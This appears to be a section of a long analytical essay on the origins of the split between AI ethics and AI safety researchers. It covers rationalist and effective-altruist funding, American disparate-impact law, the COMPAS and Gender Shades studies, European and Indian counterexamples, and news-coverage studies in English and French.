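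Tel Aviv is of limited use as an example of a rationalist community without a frontier AI developer. It has a LessWrong group, and Israel has had vigorous legal criticism of surveillance, including the Association for Civil Rights in Israel's court challenge to the tracking of mobile phones during the Covid pandemic. But Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Its presence complicates the comparison even if a company that has yet to release a model doesn't count as a frontier developer. Only the years before 2024 avoid this problem, and Israel had just four respondents in the 2022 survey.

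All four places had people who put present harms first, so the absence of a well-known quarrel isn't simply due to the absence of an ethics camp. This counts only somewhat against the view that a rationalist community is enough to produce hostility, because a dispute in Czech or Hebrew could have gone unnoticed abroad, and the groups may have been too small to bother each other.

### The years before large grants

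*Measuring the Machine* (2026) warns that blaming the divide solely on financial interests and competition would be simplistic, though it counts both as contributing factors. Open Philanthropy made AI risk an official focus in 2016, so the years before then offer the best view of the rationalist community without effective altruism's large grants.

By the time effective altruist money arrived, SL4 had come and gone, LessWrong was seven years old, and workshops were running in Berkeley. The community's survey drew more than a thousand responses every time it ran between 2011 and 2014, considerably more than in recent years. Members already had a shared vocabulary, a forum and a central worry, so the money cannot have created the separate agenda.

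The future donors were hard to persuade. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, published a long criticism of Yudkowsky's institute on LessWrong, where readers voted it among the most popular posts. He and other leading effective altruists changed their minds over the next few years. According to Justen, the Oxford philosophers who started effective altruism and the rationalists of the San Francisco Bay Area influenced each other. Still, the sequence suggests that the rationalist community's influence worked partly through money, by convincing donors who then paid for the fellowships and organisations that made the community larger and more self-sufficient.

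However, the early community already had money, because Thiel and other wealthy individuals supported Yudkowsky's institute long before Open Philanthropy did. These early years are also of little use for studying the split itself. The ethics camp took shape only in the mid-2010s, shortly before Open Philanthropy's grants began. Until then, the rationalists could have a separate agenda, but there was hardly anyone on the other side for them to be hostile to or to form separate networks from.

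Disputes within the safety camp offer another way to separate the community's influence from that of funding. Justen reports "open wounds" and persistent online attacks between people close to Yudkowsky and people close to Open Philanthropy, particularly over whether Anthropic is a cautious company or a hypocritical one. Some rationalists are therefore now distant from the largest donor, and others have posted on LessWrong for years without taking a grant or a job from any effective altruist organisation. Nobody appears to have compared these rationalists' contact with ethics researchers to that of Open Philanthropy's grantees. If both groups know and cite ethics researchers equally rarely, the community keeps the networks apart without help from the grants, but if these rationalists have more contact, the money matters more than the forum.

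## American civil-rights law and activism in the criticism of technology

By the 2010s, American lawyers and campaigners had spent decades showing that employers, lenders and police forces treated some groups worse than others, and they turned to the software these institutions were buying. According to the civil-rights explanation, this tradition gave the ethics camp its questions, measurements and sense of who the opponent was. The rationalists had come to AI through probability and philosophy, so the two groups would have disagreed about which problems were serious no matter who funded them.

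### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. When it took effect, Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, began to require passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. The tests kept out far more Black than white workers, and the company could not show that they measured ability to do the work. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that such a requirement could be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Under this doctrine, called disparate impact, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it harms a protected group much more than others. Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 1991 (National Law Review, *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional*, 2026).

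In 1978, several federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted a rule of thumb for deciding what "much harder" meant. Under the guidelines published by the EEOC (2024), officials compare each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. They generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black applicants take a test, and that 60 of the white and 40 of the Black applicants pass. The Black selection rate divided by the white rate is 0.67, which is below 0.8, so the test fails the four-fifths rule. At least 48 Black applicants would have to pass for the test to meet it.

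Officials do not judge a test by the ratio alone. If three of five white applicants and two of five Black applicants pass, the ratio is again 0.67, but a single person accounts for the difference, and officials may disregard it. Pass rates of 60% and 50% give a ratio of 0.83, above the threshold, but with 10,000 applicants in each group, chance could not plausibly explain the gap, and officials may still treat it as adverse impact. An employer with a low ratio can defend the test by showing that it predicts job performance. If two tests serve the employer about equally well, the guidelines require the one with the smaller adverse impact. Employers must keep records of applicants and staff by race and sex to make these comparisons possible.

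### From a legal test to a software metric

The doctrine of disparate impact suits the study of software unusually well. A program has no motives, so a law that required proof of bad intent would be hard to apply to it, but anyone with the right records can compute the ratio of outcomes between groups. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, note that researchers have tried to express American anti-discrimination law in statistical terms since the late 1960s. Computer scientists who study fairness have since borrowed "disparate impact", "disparate treatment" and "equal opportunity" as names for properties of algorithms.

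The EEOC later applied the test to AI. Mondaq's *EEOC Releases New AI Guidance For Employers* (2023) describes guidance under which employers were responsible for adverse impact even when an outside company had supplied the hiring tool and vouched for it.

Fairness researchers often borrowed carelessly from American civil-rights law. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticize them for treating one part of the law, the ratio, as the whole. Popular fairness toolkits then built the ratio in. A developer whose toolkit reports a ratio of 0.81 may conclude that her program is lawful, but the result only means that officials are less likely to investigate it. The mistake is also good evidence for the civil-rights explanation, at least of the field's agenda, because a field that had grown out of, say, Confucian ethics or software engineering would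 have had little reason to choose 0.8 as its threshold.

### The civil-rights principles of 2014

On 27 February 2014, a coalition that included the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union released the *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*. The White House was then halfway through a 90-day review of how companies and the government used large collections of data. According to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), the release was the first time national civil-rights organisations had spoken publicly about what privacy and big data meant for disadvantaged groups. Among other things, the coalition called for an end to "high-tech profiling", fairness in automated decisions and protection from inaccurate data. It wanted data that would document inequality, so it did not oppose data collection as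 such.

The principles helped bring campaigners and researchers together. That October, Data & Society, then a new research institute, held a conference in Washington with The Leadership Conference and the think tank New America. Data & Society's *Data & Civil Rights* (2014) lists criminal justice, education, employment, finance, health and housing as its subjects. Guests came from civil-rights groups, government, industry, philanthropy and universities. Most of the ethics camp's later subjects were already on the programme, and their order of priority came from the civil-rights movement.

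Like the rationalists' agenda, the civil-rights agenda took shape before Open Philanthropy made grants for work on AI risk. But American foundations had people at the Washington conference, and may have helped decide which civil-rights concerns people could build careers on.

### COMPAS and two meanings of a fair score

In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Its reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. They excluded those scored at parole, probation or other later stages, matched the rest with criminal records, and checked whom the police arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the following counts, in which "higher risk" means a score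 of 5 or more.

| Outcome and label | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants whom the police did not rearrest, the program had labeled 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants higher risk. Among those whom the police did rearrest, it had labeled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

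Northpointe replied that a score meant much the same thing for Black and white defendants. Among those labeled higher-risk, the police rearrested 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants, so a judge could read the label the same way for both groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal of the federal courts, also concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias.

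Both sides could cite the same table. ProPublica divided the number of Black defendants wrongly labeled higher-risk, 805, by the number of Black defendants who did not reoffend, which gives 45%. Dividing it by the number of Black defendants labeled higher-risk gives 37%, against 41% for white defendants, which reverses the comparison. Even ProPublica confused the two rates in its answer to Northpointe, when it described the 45% as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom the program had misclassified.

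Computer scientists soon proved that no cleverer program could have satisfied everyone. For any group, the share of harmless people with a higher-risk label is

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*),

where *p* is the share of the group whom the police rearrest, *v* is the share of higher-risk labels that turn out to be right, and *m* is the share of rearrested people whom the program had labelled low risk. In Broward County, *p* was 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants. Suppose that COMPAS had been equally reliable for both, with *v* at 61% and *m* at 37%, the figures for all defendants together. Then *f* would still have been 42% for Black and 26% for white defendants. With *v* and *m* equal, the gap closes only if the rearrest rates are equal too, or if the program never labels a harmless person higher risk.

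The formula does not determine which kind of fairness a court should want. It also relies on arrests as an accurate measure of crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, policing causes part of the difference between 51% and 39%. ProPublica cites a 2013 study of another risk score, in which Canadian researchers raised this possibility and noted that racial gaps in the scores appeared more consistently in the United States than in Canada.

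The research also depended on American conditions other than civil-rights law. The reporters needed Florida's open-records rules to get the scores, and they needed a sheriff's office that recorded each defendant's race.

### Gender Shades and the FAccT conference

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) applied the same method to face analysis. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another. They built a more balanced collection and used it to test three commercial programs that guess a person's sex, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

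Sorting people by race and sex at once also has a legal origin. In 1989 the law professor Kimberlé Crenshaw wrote about Black women who had sued General Motors. The company could answer a charge of sex discrimination by pointing to the white women it employed, and a charge of race discrimination by pointing to the Black men, and the court refused to let the women combine the two claims. Crenshaw called for an "intersectional" analysis, and Buolamwini and Gebru used that word in the subtitle of their paper.

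They presented the work at the first meeting of what is now FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, nearly three years before Gebru left Google. FAccT has become one of the ethics camp's two main conferences and has met in Seoul (2022), Rio de Janeiro (2024) and Athens (2025).

Its subject matter was less international, at least at first. In *WEIRD FAccTs* ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) checked 416 papers from 2018 to 2022 for where the people in their data lived. Of the 128 papers with usable information, 84% had only Western participants, and 63% had only Americans. By comparison, 73% of papers at CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, relied on Western samples.

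Septiandri and colleagues also report that Americans made up 93.6% of all participants, but they counted a dataset again each time a paper used it. The 1,000 people in a German collection of credit records, which 13 papers used, therefore became 13,000 participants. The Broward County defendants in the COMPAS data were also counted repeatedly, because that dataset had become a standard exercise. The share of papers is a better guide. It describes the people studied, not the researchers, and covers less than a third of the papers, but it suggests that someone who learned the field in Seoul or Athens would have learned it largely from American examples.

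### Why concern for humanity can sound like neglect

A researcher could spend a whole career measuring error rates by race and still wish safety researchers well. But some habits that are useful in civil-rights work make it hard to interpret the safety camp's language charitably.

People who litigate discrimination learn to distrust totals. In the example of the test that 60 white and 40 Black applicants pass, half of all applicants pass, but that overall figure doesn't show the difference between the groups. "Humanity" is also a total, so when somebody says that humanity is at risk, a person with this training will want to know which people are being harmed and who will decide what to do about it.

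Civil-rights activists also have a long memory of being told to wait. Martin Luther King wrote from Birmingham jail in 1963 that "This 'Wait' has almost always meant 'Never.'" When a safety researcher ranks extinction above discrimination, someone who knows that history may hear another request to wait, though the researcher may mean only to compare the size of the two risks. Mitchell's remark in 2023 that ignoring active harms was a privilege makes sense in light of this history.

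Good intentions also don't count under the disparate-impact standard. An employer who sincerely believed in an aptitude test could still lose in court because of the test's effects. A critic who applies the same standard to the safety camp will judge it by where the money and attention went, which may be why evidence of sincerity has done little to settle the dispute.

Buolamwini writes in *Unmasking AI* (2023) that existential risk makes her think of the people AI systems already harm. She argues that treating hypothetical dangers as more important draws resources and legislators' attention away from those people. She does not oppose efforts to prevent deadly AI.

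The civil-rights tradition does not make everyone in it hostile, though. Researchers made the sharpest attacks of 2023, and the older civil-rights organisations seem to have played little part in them. Maya Wiley, the president of The Leadership Conference, joined Musk and Altman at the Senate's first forum on AI that September. If the tradition alone had produced the quarrel, one would expect the NAACP to have led it. Something in the researchers' own situation must also matter, such as competition for the same reporters, conferences and jobs.

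### The safety camp's reply

Safety researchers answer that a catastrophe would not spare the people the ethics camp wants to protect. Poor countries and poor people usually fare worst in a disaster, and extinction would end every struggle for equality. This is a good answer to the claim that only the privileged have reason to worry, but it holds only if the danger is real, which many critics dispute.

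A second reply is that people can become more worried about one harm without becoming less worried about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which still concerned them more. This is evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts the public, but it doesn't settle whether such talk distracts foundations or legislators, who have limited money and time.

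Some writers deny that the two problems are separate. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book about making machines do what people want, discusses COMPAS. Courts wanted to predict crime, but the developers had records of arrests, so the program learned from those. A much more powerful system could go wrong in the same way if its makers gave it a convenient substitute for the real goal. The comparison is sound as engineering, but a better-aligned COMPAS might still help to jail people for reasons the community rejects. Christian's framing leaves open who should choose the goal, which is the ethics camp's main question.

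Longtermists also claim part of the civil-rights tradition. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill describes future people as disenfranchised, because they cannot vote or bargain. The analogy is fair up to a point, but NAACP members can object to what their leaders say, while nobody can ask people who don't yet exist whether a California laboratory represents them. An activist who has spent years fighting for a say in decisions may resent the comparison.

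### European rights and French statistics

Critics of algorithms in Europe can rely on different law. Data protection law gives people rights over information about them and restricts decisions made by machines alone. The European Union's charter of fundamental rights covers privacy as well as discrimination. A complainant can therefore challenge a system without comparing groups or calculating a selection ratio. In February 2020, for example, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a government system that combined databases to look for welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life.

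The American tradition has had some influence in Europe. EU law also forbids indirect discrimination, which closely resembles disparate impact, and British ministers had *Griggs* in mind when they put a similar idea into the Sex Discrimination Act of 1975. The larger difference is that American employers have had to collect data on racial and ethnic origin, while EU law treats such data as sensitive and generally forbids organisations to process it, with exceptions.

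France went further in 2007, when its Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could not classify people by race or ethnic origin, because the constitution guarantees equality without distinction of either. Researchers may use names, nationality or birthplace. They can also send out matched CVs with different surnames to see who gets an interview, but they could not repeat ProPublica's table with French court records.

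In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International, challenged an algorithm that the French family benefits agency uses to choose which households to investigate. They objected that it gave higher risk scores to people with low incomes, single parents and some disabled people who worked. The complaint fits the ethics camp's agenda, but race is largely missing from it. So a country can have an ethics agenda without the American measurements, though that agenda will differ from the American one.

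American researchers may also soon have less to measure. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional and said they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC had already stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), in October the agency sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw the guidelines' interpretive parts, which probably include the four-fifths rule. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records by race and sex. The agency also wants to abolish the yearly report on staff by race and sex that large employers have filed for almost sixty years, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026).

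Title VII remains in force, so workers can still sue, and some states have their own reporting rules. But over the next few years, researchers could use the retreat to test whether the law drives the ethics camp's agenda. If it does, American papers on disparate impact should become rarer or turn to other harms, as French activists have done. If researchers now follow the agenda out of habit, they should keep writing such papers.

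### Caste and the limits of the American categories

Sambasivan and colleagues, who worked at Google, studied what fairness research misses in India. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers with long experience of marginalised Indian communities, and examined how the Indian government and companies were using AI. They observe that most fairness research looks at race and gender as Americans understand them. It has little to offer Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste order, when a lender's software turns them down.

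Sambasivan and colleagues give several reasons why adding caste to the list of categories would not be enough. Half of India's people had no internet access at the time, and the digital records mostly described middle-class men, so a program could treat every group in its data equally and still fail most of the country. India also pursues equality partly through reservations, which set aside public jobs and university places for disadvantaged castes. Such quotas require a different calculation from a ratio of selection rates. A finding of bias also has less effect where few journalists, researchers and officials can act on it. Americans won bans on facial recognition with the help of public datasets, open-records laws and an attentive press. Sambasivan and colleagues fear that a fair model without such institutions would be "window dressing".

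They also found that of the 138 papers FAccT published in 2019 and 2020, only one, on predictive policing in Delhi, dealt in depth with a non-Western setting. This agrees with the finding of Septiandri and colleagues, although the two counts measure different things.

India has its own tradition of asking who is harmed and who holds power. Sambasivan and colleagues draw on B. R. Ambedkar, the jurist who led the Dalit movement in the first half of the twentieth century. If asking such questions were enough to produce hostility, Indian critics who follow Ambedkar should be as suspicious of talk about humanity's future as American critics are. The study's 36 interviews cannot show whether this is so, because they dealt with fairness and took place before the quarrel of 2023. They do show that Indian critics had reason to find the American ethics camp parochial too, a complaint that the picture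 of two opposing camps leaves out.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Netherlands is the hardest test, because algorithmic discrimination did enormous damage there. Dutch parents pay for private daycare and claim part of the cost back from the state. The tax authority used a program to estimate which claims were fraudulent, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* records that nationality was one of its risk factors. Thompson (2024) reports in *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* that officials also singled out people with dual nationality and a "foreign-sounding name".

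The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayment, sometimes of more than €100,000. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* describes families in poverty, couples who separated and people who died by suicide, and notes that the overwhelming majority of the victims had immigrant backgrounds. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Dutch critics did not need the American tradition to see what was wrong in the childcare benefits scandal. A lawyer, a few journalists and two members of parliament pursued the case for years. DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) quotes the data protection authority's finding that the tax office's approach was "unlawful, discriminatory and contrary to privacy legislation". The finding addresses discrimination and privacy together, as European law does.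 Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) described the case as racial profiling, a term with an American history, but it appeared nine months after the government had fallen.

The proposed remedy also differed from the usual American one. In *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva call for a binding ban on using data about nationality and ethnicity, or proxies for them, when the authorities score people for the risk of crime or fraud. American civil-rights lawyers have usually wanted institutions to record race so that others can check for bias. The Dutch victims had suffered because officials recorded where they came from and used it against them.

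The criticism has continued. In its report for 2023, the data protection authority complained that "very little has changed" and pointed to an algorithm at the student finance agency. NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026) includes a May 2026 headline about a commission that urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling.

There is little sign that the scandal led to hostility to AI safety. Amnesty International, OpenGlobalRights and the data protection authority blame the tax office and the government, and for most of the scandal nobody in Dutch politics was asking them to worry about superintelligence instead. The years after 2023 are better evidence, because by then the Netherlands had its own AI safety groups. The Existential Risk Observatory had opened in Amsterdam in 2021, and Joep Meindertsma founded the protest group PauseAI in Utrecht in 2023. Some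 Dutch academics do attack the idea of human-level AI. Iris van Rooij of Radboud University and her colleagues argued in 2024 that nobody could build it by present methods. But they argued from cognitive science and wrote in English for an international audience, so their work is poor evidence that the scandal turned Dutch critics against AI safety.

Nobody seems to have studied how the parents' lawyers, the digital-rights groups and the safety activists regard each other, and a dispute in Dutch could easily have escaped notice abroad. The Netherlands did produce forceful, rights-based criticism of algorithms without the American tradition, so an ethics agenda does not require that tradition. If these groups really do not quarrel, such criticism is also not enough to cause hostility between ethics and safety. Even then, the absence of the American tradition might not be the reason for the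 calm, because the Netherlands also has no frontier developer and conducts its politics in Dutch.

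## English as a language and the English-language press

English could have contributed to the split in two ways, through newspapers and through the language itself, and each needs its own evidence. Nearly every AI researcher can read the arguments Americans and Britons have had over AI, whereas few people abroad can read the arguments Dutch lawyers and journalists had in Dutch over the childcare-benefits scandal.

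One claim is that the American and British press may have turned what would otherwise be a milder difference of interests between AI ethics and AI safety into a two-sided quarrel. A reporter who covers a warning about extinction will usually look for someone who disagrees, and a researcher on discrimination is an obvious person to call. Readers learn that AI has two kinds of critic who object to each other's priorities. Members of each camp also see what the other said about them, often reduced to its harshest sentence.

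The quarrel could have spread through the shared use of English, without any newspaper coverage. AI researchers in most countries publish in English, and many also argue in English on social media. A doctoral student in Zurich can read an insult posted in California within the hour and take a side, even if Swiss newspapers aren't covering the dispute.

If the English-language press is responsible, hostility should depend on how a country's newspapers cover AI. It should be common in Ireland and Australia, which have no frontier developer, and rarer in Germany. If the language itself is responsible, hostility should depend on what each researcher reads. A German who reads a lot of English-language social media should be about as hostile as an American colleague, while a German who reads only German should be barely aware of the quarrel.

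Some publications could take a side in the dispute and carry it abroad at the same time. *Nature*, for example, is a British journal that scientists everywhere read. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which the journal's editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, the *Washington Post* published an article in which critics said that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". Bristow and colleagues record the complaint that talk of existential risk benefits media companies. Some journalism about AI also depends on donors who have their own views.

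Two articles from one summer can't show how the press usually behaves. For that, researchers have collected news stories by the thousand.

### American and British newspapers before ChatGPT

*Robots vs algorithmes* (Crépel and Cardon, 2022) analyses 29,342 articles on AI and algorithms published between 2015 and 2019 by 27 American and 20 British news sources. Crépel and Cardon first labelled 2,000 headlines by hand as critical or not. "Robots put jobs at risk" counted as critical, for example, while "Need a lawyer? There's an algorithm for that" did not. They then trained a program on these labels, corrected it over several rounds and applied it to the whole collection. It classified 2,091 articles (7.1%) as critical.

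Crépel and Cardon then extracted the most common terms from the critical articles and linked those that appeared in the same sentence. A clustering program sorted the resulting map of 2,991 terms into 23 groups. The two largest groups lay at opposite ends of the map. One, with 22% of the critical articles, was about algorithms on the web, such as Facebook's news feed and YouTube's recommendations. The other, with 18%, was about the future of AI, including machines that might surpass people or wipe them out. Crépel and Cardon read the map as a scale from software built into everyday surroundings to machines that act alone. They divided it into two parts of similar size and compared the terms in each.

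| | "Robots" half | "Algorithms" half |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Robots, driverless cars, weapons | Search engines, social networks, facial recognition |
| Victims | Humans, humankind, workers, soldiers | Users, women, children, Black people, gay people |
| Harms | Extinction, loss of control, job losses | Bias, surveillance, misinformation, censorship |
| Time | "The next 50 years", "this century" | "This week", "recent months" |
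| People named | Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom, Isaac Asimov | Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Donald Trump |

The columns look a good deal like the two camps, down to the contrast between humanity as a whole and particular groups of people. Crépel and Cardon call the writing about robots "prophecy", because it announces a distant danger without saying who is responsible or what a government could do. The writing about algorithms is "critique", because it names companies, victims and possible laws. An ethics researcher who met the safety camp's subject mainly in such articles could easily have concluded that it was a way of avoiding politics. (The contrast fits the safety camp less well since 2023, when its members began to ask for moratoriums and treaties.)

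The articles end in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT and more than three before the pause letter. The groups on web algorithms and on the future of AI stayed fairly stable over the five years, so neither the chatbot nor the letter created these two ways of writing about AI. By the time the camps clashed in 2023, reporters had been writing both kinds of story for years and only had to combine them in the same article.

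However, the resemblance to the camps is looser than the table suggests. The "robots" half includes articles on job losses (14% of the critical articles) and autonomous weapons (11%), which worry people in both camps. It also includes articles on sex robots, which are not a central concern of either. Only the group on the future of AI comes close to the safety camp's agenda, and it contains about 380 of the 29,342 articles.

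The division into two is also partly the researchers' own choice. Their program found 23 groups, with chatbots and voice assistants somewhere in the middle, and the researchers split these into two halves. The program assigned each article to a single group, so an article about both discrimination and extinction would have counted as one or the other. The sizes of the halves are uncertain too. The published article puts 53% of the critical articles in the "robots" half, and Crépel's later slides put 48% there.

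More importantly, a newspaper can print one article on YouTube's recommendations and another on superintelligence without any quarrel between the two kinds of critic. *Mapping AI issues in media through NLP methods*, a companion paper on the same research, says that the two forms of criticism "coexist" in the media. Crépel and Cardon even see one as drawing on the other, since critics of algorithms often describe a "black box" that its own makers cannot control, and this description takes some of its force from the old image of the robot that escapes its inventor.

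Their work is therefore good evidence that the American and British press published two separate sets of stories about AI before 2020. It isn't evidence that journalists set the camps against each other, and because it doesn't include newspapers from elsewhere, it can't show that the pattern was unique to English.

### French newspapers

Anne Bellon and Julia Velkovska studied 35,237 articles published between 2000 and 2019 in French newspapers and a few weekly magazines. Orange, the French telecommunications company, has published a summary of their work. They used a topic model, which groups articles by the words they share, and found four broad topics: robots and other machines that people deal with directly, the use of AI in particular industries, the economic stakes, and ethics. The ethics topic covered privacy and algorithmic discrimination, and concerned present technology "but especially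 the developments to come".

Present and future worries seem to fall into one topic in the French articles, but at opposite ends of a map in the American and British ones. Most of this contrast may come from the methods, although it is also what one would expect if the English-language press had divided the subject. A model with only four topics for everything journalists write about AI is likely to put most of the worries in the same one. Crépel and Cardon first discarded the 93% of articles without a critical headline, then sorted the rest into 23 groups. Sorting all 29,342 of their articles into four topics might well put extinction and facial recognition together in English too.

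The difference in the periods covered matters less. The French collection starts fifteen years earlier, but it has only 700 articles from 2000, compared with 7,288 from 2018, so much of it dates from the same years as the English collection. The French collection also includes regional papers, which were especially likely to run stories about robots in schools and hospitals.

Bellon and Velkovska found that French journalists also dramatized AI, borrowing freely from science fiction and presenting the technology as a sudden break with the past. In interviews, four journalists said they needed to interest readers, and above all editors, in a technical subject. The scientists whom Bellon and Velkovska interviewed complained about the coverage and described their own work as slow and continuous. A taste for spectacle in the press is therefore not enough to divide AI's critics into camps.

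A fairer comparison would use the same method in both languages. *Analyse des récits médiatiques de l'IA* (Crépel, 2023) came close by presenting the English map beside a French collection from Shaping AI, the project behind the four-country consultation of experts. The French collection contains 45,608 articles from 281 sources over the ten years to January 2021. A program marked 4,261 as critical and 8,900 as promising. The critical share, 9.3%, is slightly higher than in the English collection, so French journalists do not seem to have been less critical of AI.

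The French program made many mistakes, though. Of the 200 articles the team checked by hand, the program had apparently marked 19 as critical, nine of them correctly. Crépel also mapped French criticism and promises together to see where each was common, so the French map can't be compared directly with the English one. Repeating the English analysis on only the critical French articles would be the most direct test of whether the gap between robots and algorithms is an Anglophone habit.

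French newspapers also divided over AI, but along a different line. Researchers who examined 13,795 articles from nine national papers, together with posts on X and Facebook, found that the papers' vocabularies had diverged by political leaning in 2020–2022. *L'Humanité*, *Libération*, *Le Monde* and *La Croix*, on the left and centre-left, wrote more about facial recognition, civil liberties and regulation. *Les Échos*, *Le Figaro* and *La Tribune*, further to the right, wrote more about innovation and the economy. This disagreement, between people who distrust AI and people who want France to have more of it, gives critics of surveillance no particular reason to attack people who fear losing control of AI.

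On French social media, the people who talked about AI taking over were often not researchers. Between 2020 and 2022, conspiracy theories made up 9.4% of the discussion of AI on Facebook, and many of them tied AI to Covid vaccines. That may have made loss of control over AI a less respectable subject for French academics, though no one has shown that it did. The data end in 2022, before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether the French press took up the American dispute in spring 2023.

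### News in English from 27 countries, and from six

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares news from 27 countries in Africa, Asia, Europe, the Middle East, North America and Oceania, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Its search was limited to articles in English, so it cannot show what difference the language makes.

The study used GPT-4o to find articles that described harm from AI and to classify the harms. Of the 16,312 articles that described harm, 50.6% mentioned harm to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal problems and violations of rights, including discrimination and loss of privacy. Risks to people's thinking and emotions followed at 14.2%, and unsafe content at 8.3%. Existential risk came fifth, at 7.2%, and environmental harm last, at 1.9%.

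Existential risk's fifth-place ranking is imprecise. The researchers began with twelve categories and dropped six because GPT-4o recognised them poorly, so its rank among all twelve is unknown. Even on the remaining six, in a check of 1,060 harms that people had also labelled, GPT-4o put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category. An error of that size could easily reverse fourth and fifth place, but it is much less likely to explain why rights appeared in more than four times as many articles as existential risk.

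This gap counts against a common complaint in the ethics camp, that extinction crowded everything else out of the news. The ethics camp's subjects were far more common in English-language coverage that included all of 2023. The complaint could still be right about prominence, since an article count gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph in the business section. The results also pool almost three years, so they can't show how much attention extinction received in the weeks after the pause letter.

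The figures are for regions, not countries. Existential risk was most common in articles from Europe and the Middle East (9.0% each) and least common in those from Africa. Since the European articles were all in English, British outlets presumably supplied many of them, and the 9.0% is a poor guide to what people read in Germany or France.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, gives national figures. It covers the same months in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, again in English only. GPT-4o found 12,385 articles that described harm and sorted the harms into seven categories from a standard list of AI risks. Its average F1 score was 0.90, up from 0.60 in the larger study. The table shows the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each of four categories.

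| Country | Discrimination and toxic content | Malicious use | Misinformation | Social, economic and environmental harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 20.5% | 38.6% | 21.9% | 34.5% |
| Britain | 21.2% | 38.0% | 18.4% | 36.8% |
| India | 15.5% | 34.5% | 16.4% | 28.9% |
| Israel | 25.9% | 34.9% | 15.4% | 25.1% |
| South Africa | 24.2% | 32.5% | 18.9% | 44.6% |
| United States | 20.2% | 31.1% | 19.5% | 37.3% |

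The countries differ by more than chance would explain in every category except privacy and security. South African papers mentioned social, economic and environmental harm in 44.6% of articles and Israeli papers in 25.1%, although both covered much the same technology. Because all the articles are in English, language alone can't explain the differences, and local politics, readers and owners must matter too. This refutes only the crude claim that everyone who writes in English writes alike. It doesn't show what a paper in Hebrew, Hindi or Zulu would have printed.

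The study has no separate category for existential risk. It puts extinction under the safety and failures of AI systems, along with unreliable chatbots. Israeli (21.4%) and American (20.0%) newspapers had the highest shares in that category, but the percentages don't separate coverage of extinction from coverage of unreliability.

Allaham and colleagues read some of the American articles more closely and found that outlets with different politics raised different complaints within the same categories. Right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles, and left-wing outlets in 24.9%. But the right-wing outlets often complained that chatbots and moderators treated conservatives unfairly, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. On safety and failures, right-wing outlets tended to write about the end of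 civilisation and left-wing ones about weak safeguards. The larger study likewise found existential risk in 9.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% of those from left-wing ones.

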